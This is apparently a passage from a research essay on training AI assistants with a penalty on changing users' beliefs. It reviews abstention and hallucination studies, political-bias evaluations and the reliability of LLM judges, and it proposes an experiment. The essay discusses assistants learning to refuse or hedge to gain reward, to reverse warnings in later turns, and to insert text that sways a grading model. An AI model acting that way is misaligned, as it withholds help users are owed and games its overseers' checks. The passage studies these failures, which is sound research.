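| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The first row fits the theory exactly. With four options, even a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so guessing is always better than abstaining, and neither model abstained. In the last row, Granite went too far, refusing every question and earning 0.3 on each. If it had kept the habits it learned when abstaining earned nothing, it would have earned about 0.32, because most of the few answers it gave with those habits were right. That difference is too small to mean much on a test of around 100 questions, but the jump from 7 to 100 per cent abstention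 is large enough to matter. A modest change in one number took Granite from answering nearly everything to answering nothing, which resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's worry about searching for a safe penalty weight. Qwen, the larger and more accurate model, changed more gradually.

The same study shows that a model may fail to learn an evasive habit that would increase its reward. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no examples to reward. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained. When Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of abstention, it abstained on 81 per cent of problems at the same reward. The fine-tuning itself accounts for some of that increase, but the contrast suggests that a belief-change penalty would first encourage whatever evasions a model already produces.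 Chatbots often hedge and refuse, but they seldom give a clear warning and then persuade the user to disregard it, so offsetting would probably appear later, if at all.

Developers' usual tests push in the opposite direction. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a test awarding 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else always favours guessing over admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine score this way. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Answering then earns more than abstaining only if

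p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

At a threshold of 0.9, for instance, a model loses nine points for a mistake. The paper presents a theory and a proposal, and does not report training a model this way. The same researchers developed the argument further in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026).

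A model can abstain much more often and still give almost as many correct answers. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the 2025 paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. o4-mini abstained on 1 per cent of questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. If o4-mini had abstained that often at random, its correct answers would have fallen to about 12 per cent. The newer model must therefore have been fairly good at abstaining on questions it would have got wrong, although the two models differ in many other ways and this was not a controlled test of a penalty.

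The analogy is imperfect because the two penalties apply to different answers. A penalty for mistakes depends on what the model knows, so if the assistant is certain that the two medicines interact, the plain answer stays best however severe the penalty. A belief-change penalty would still apply to that answer, because it depends on what the user believes. The work of Jha and colleagues still supports a more limited point, that reinforcement learning can quickly turn a highly rewarded non-answer into a habit.

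### Political questions

Training on political questions is more closely related to belief change, because developers have said they don't want chatbots to sway voters. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward Claude for replies that match written character traits. One trait is not producing "rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views". Another is presenting data "without suggesting that the human needs to change their mindset". The second is almost a rule against trying to change beliefs, but a model can follow it and still change someone's mind with the data.

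Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for help from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was one of the six, graded whether the two replies were equally good, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. Four of the models had these results:

| Model | Even-handed (%) | Acknowledged opposing views (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
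| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | 46 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 35 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 96 | 34 | near 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 31 | 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89 per cent. Both models are from 2025, and their developers have since released successors.

Training against undue influence evidently didn't make Claude refuse many political questions. It may have made Claude add more counterarguments, since Opus 4.1 did this most often, but the comparison can't establish that. Sonnet 4.5, also from Anthropic, did it about as often as Grok 4. Anthropic also used a system prompt to instruct its own models to be balanced, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it did not test a version of Claude without the training against undue influence.

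The middle column is also a poor measure of evasion. Some prompts called for an evaluation of the evidence, which has to mention both sides to be honest, while others called for a persuasive essay, which the same caveats could weaken.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts unjustified refusal as a form of bias, along with one-sided coverage, voicing the model's own opinions, inflaming the user and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, from neutral to emotionally charged, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. It reports that political refusals were rare, and that when bias did appear, the model was usually voicing opinions, covering the topic one-sidedly or inflaming the user. OpenAI does not count a refusal as bias if its own rules justify it, while Anthropic counts any refusal, so their findings are not directly comparable.

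A penalty on partisanship and a penalty on belief change can differ sharply for the same reply. A partisan speech would incur almost no belief-change penalty if the listener already agreed with it, because it would change almost nothing. Neutrally correcting a voter's mistake about the date of an election is not partisan, but it could incur a large belief-change penalty. The political evaluations are mainly useful as evidence that developers can discourage one-sided influence while keeping refusals low, provided they penalize refusals too.

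### Measuring evasion

Most studies now detect hedging and refusal by asking a second language model to judge the replies. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, includes the instructions for its judges. The hedging judge checks replies for opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats, and rates each reply from 1 (a clear, direct argument) to 5 (so many qualifications that the position is hard to find). The refusal judge rates replies from 1 (did exactly what the user asked) to 5 (declined without offering anything else), and is instructed to ignore caveats and apologies. A yes-or-no version of the refusal judge counts partial fulfilment as compliance.

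The study tested whether such judges keep to their verdicts. When nobody argued with them, they almost always repeated a yes-or-no verdict on hedging, and changed about 8 per cent of verdicts on refusal. When the researchers told them that three independent reviewers disagreed, the judges reversed 54 per cent of the hedging verdicts and 69 per cent of the refusal verdicts. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and most judges in practice never face an argument. The study did not train any assistants, but its results suggest by inference that if a developer uses a judge to penalize hedging during training, the assistant could learn to include text that persuades the judge.

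Judges can also differ. Anthropic's grader and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92 per cent of individual pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. But the two models' overall scores for opposing views correlated at only 0.76. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that the two models weigh the same instructions differently, with Claude focusing more on whether both replies have comparable substance.

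A truthfulness score should be reported with a measure of how often the model answers, because a model that says nothing is never wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a benchmark that sorts responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted, so readers can see whether a model made fewer errors while also answering fewer questions. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 increased the share of Granite's attempted answers that were right from 49 to 71 per cent, but the number of correct answers it gave fell by more than two-thirds. Another of their measures divides abstentions by abstentions plus errors, so a model that never answers gets a perfect score.

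For longer answers, a grader can use a checklist of facts that a good reply should contain. Even then, a full score means only that the reply contains those facts. The table below applies each measure to the two medicines.

| Reply | Refusal judge | Hedging judge | Contains the warning? | User's probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Complied | Not hedged | Yes | 0.95 |
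| Hedge | Complied | Hedged | Partly | 0.5 |
| Refusal | Refused | Not hedged | No | 0.2 |
| True but beside the point | Complied | Not hedged | No | 0.2 |
| Plain answer, ignored | Complied | Not hedged | Yes | 0.2 |
| Plain answer, then doubt in a later turn | Complied | Not hedged, if it reads only the first reply | Yes | 0.25 |

Only the last column distinguishes the plain answer from all the others. It also takes the most work to fill in, because someone has to ask users what they believe, compare that with the truth, and ask again later to see whether the assistant has changed their minds.

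None of these measures distinguishes hedging from honest uncertainty. To tell them apart, a researcher could ask the model the same question many times in a setting without the penalty and find out what information the model had.

### A direct test

Researchers training models to persuade have already built much of what a direct test would need. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards a model for the change in a simulated listener's agreement with a claim after each argument. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reads the listener's belief from its logits, the scores a language model assigns to possible next words, and rewards the persuader for the change in that belief at every turn.

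The test needs a measure of belief change that is never negative, such as KL divergence. The existing rewards are signed, so negating them would reward the assistant for pushing the belief the other way, for example by telling the user that the two medicines are safe. Signed changes in opposite directions also cancel over a conversation. The experimenter has to choose whether to apply the measure once at the end or at every turn.

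Every version of the experiment would use the same task, and the training would differ only in λ, which might be 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3. The assistant answers factual questions, and a grader who sees only the text scores the replies by a fixed rule. The questions should be ones the model always answers correctly when there is no penalty, so that any uncertainty it expresses later is not honest. The experimenter would assign the simulated listeners' starting beliefs at random, from confidently wrong to nearly right.

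The clearest prediction is that if the penalty on belief change causes the evasion, the assistant should be vaguest with listeners whose starting beliefs are furthest from the truth, even on questions it knows equally well. Neither a general loss of helpfulness nor a penalty for mistakes would produce that pattern. The assistant needs some clue about what each listener thinks for the pattern to appear, so listeners should state their views at the start.

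Some comparisons would help rule out other explanations:

- One model would receive penalties of the same size taken from unrelated conversations. If it became equally vague, the cause would be lower or noisier reward and not belief change.
- Two models would receive the penalty at different times, one at the end against an inaction baseline and the other at every turn against a stepwise baseline. Only the first should learn to reverse its answers.
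- Some models would first see a few examples of every kind of evasion. Without this step, a failure to find burying or offsetting might only mean that the model never tried them, as with Granite and the mathematics problems.
- A second grader would reward what the listener understands instead of the text, which should remove the advantage of being ignored.

The experimenter would measure hedging as the gap between the confidence a reply expresses and the confidence the model shows without the penalty, and would measure omission with a checklist written before training. To catch later reversals, the experimenter would continue the conversation for several turns after the answer and measure the listener's belief again after each one. The test should also include some tasks that reward manipulation, such as the sales pitch, because a penalty that causes a little hedging might be worthwhile if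 it prevented a lot of manipulation.

The final measurements have to come from people, because simulated listeners can react very differently than people do. If belief shifts vary as much as they did in Shen and colleagues' experiment, detecting a difference of 5 points on a 100-point scale between two values of λ would take roughly 300 people per group. Some replies are likely to leave people mistaken, so the questions should be harmless and the experimenter should tell participants the right answers afterwards. Doing several training runs at each λ would matter as much as the number of people, because even a thousand replies from one model all come from a single training run.

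The earlier derivations predict that as λ rises, users' accuracy should fall along with belief change, and fall most among users who started out wrong. It would count against the derivations if a higher λ reduced belief change only by removing manipulation, while hedging, omission and users' accuracy stayed level.
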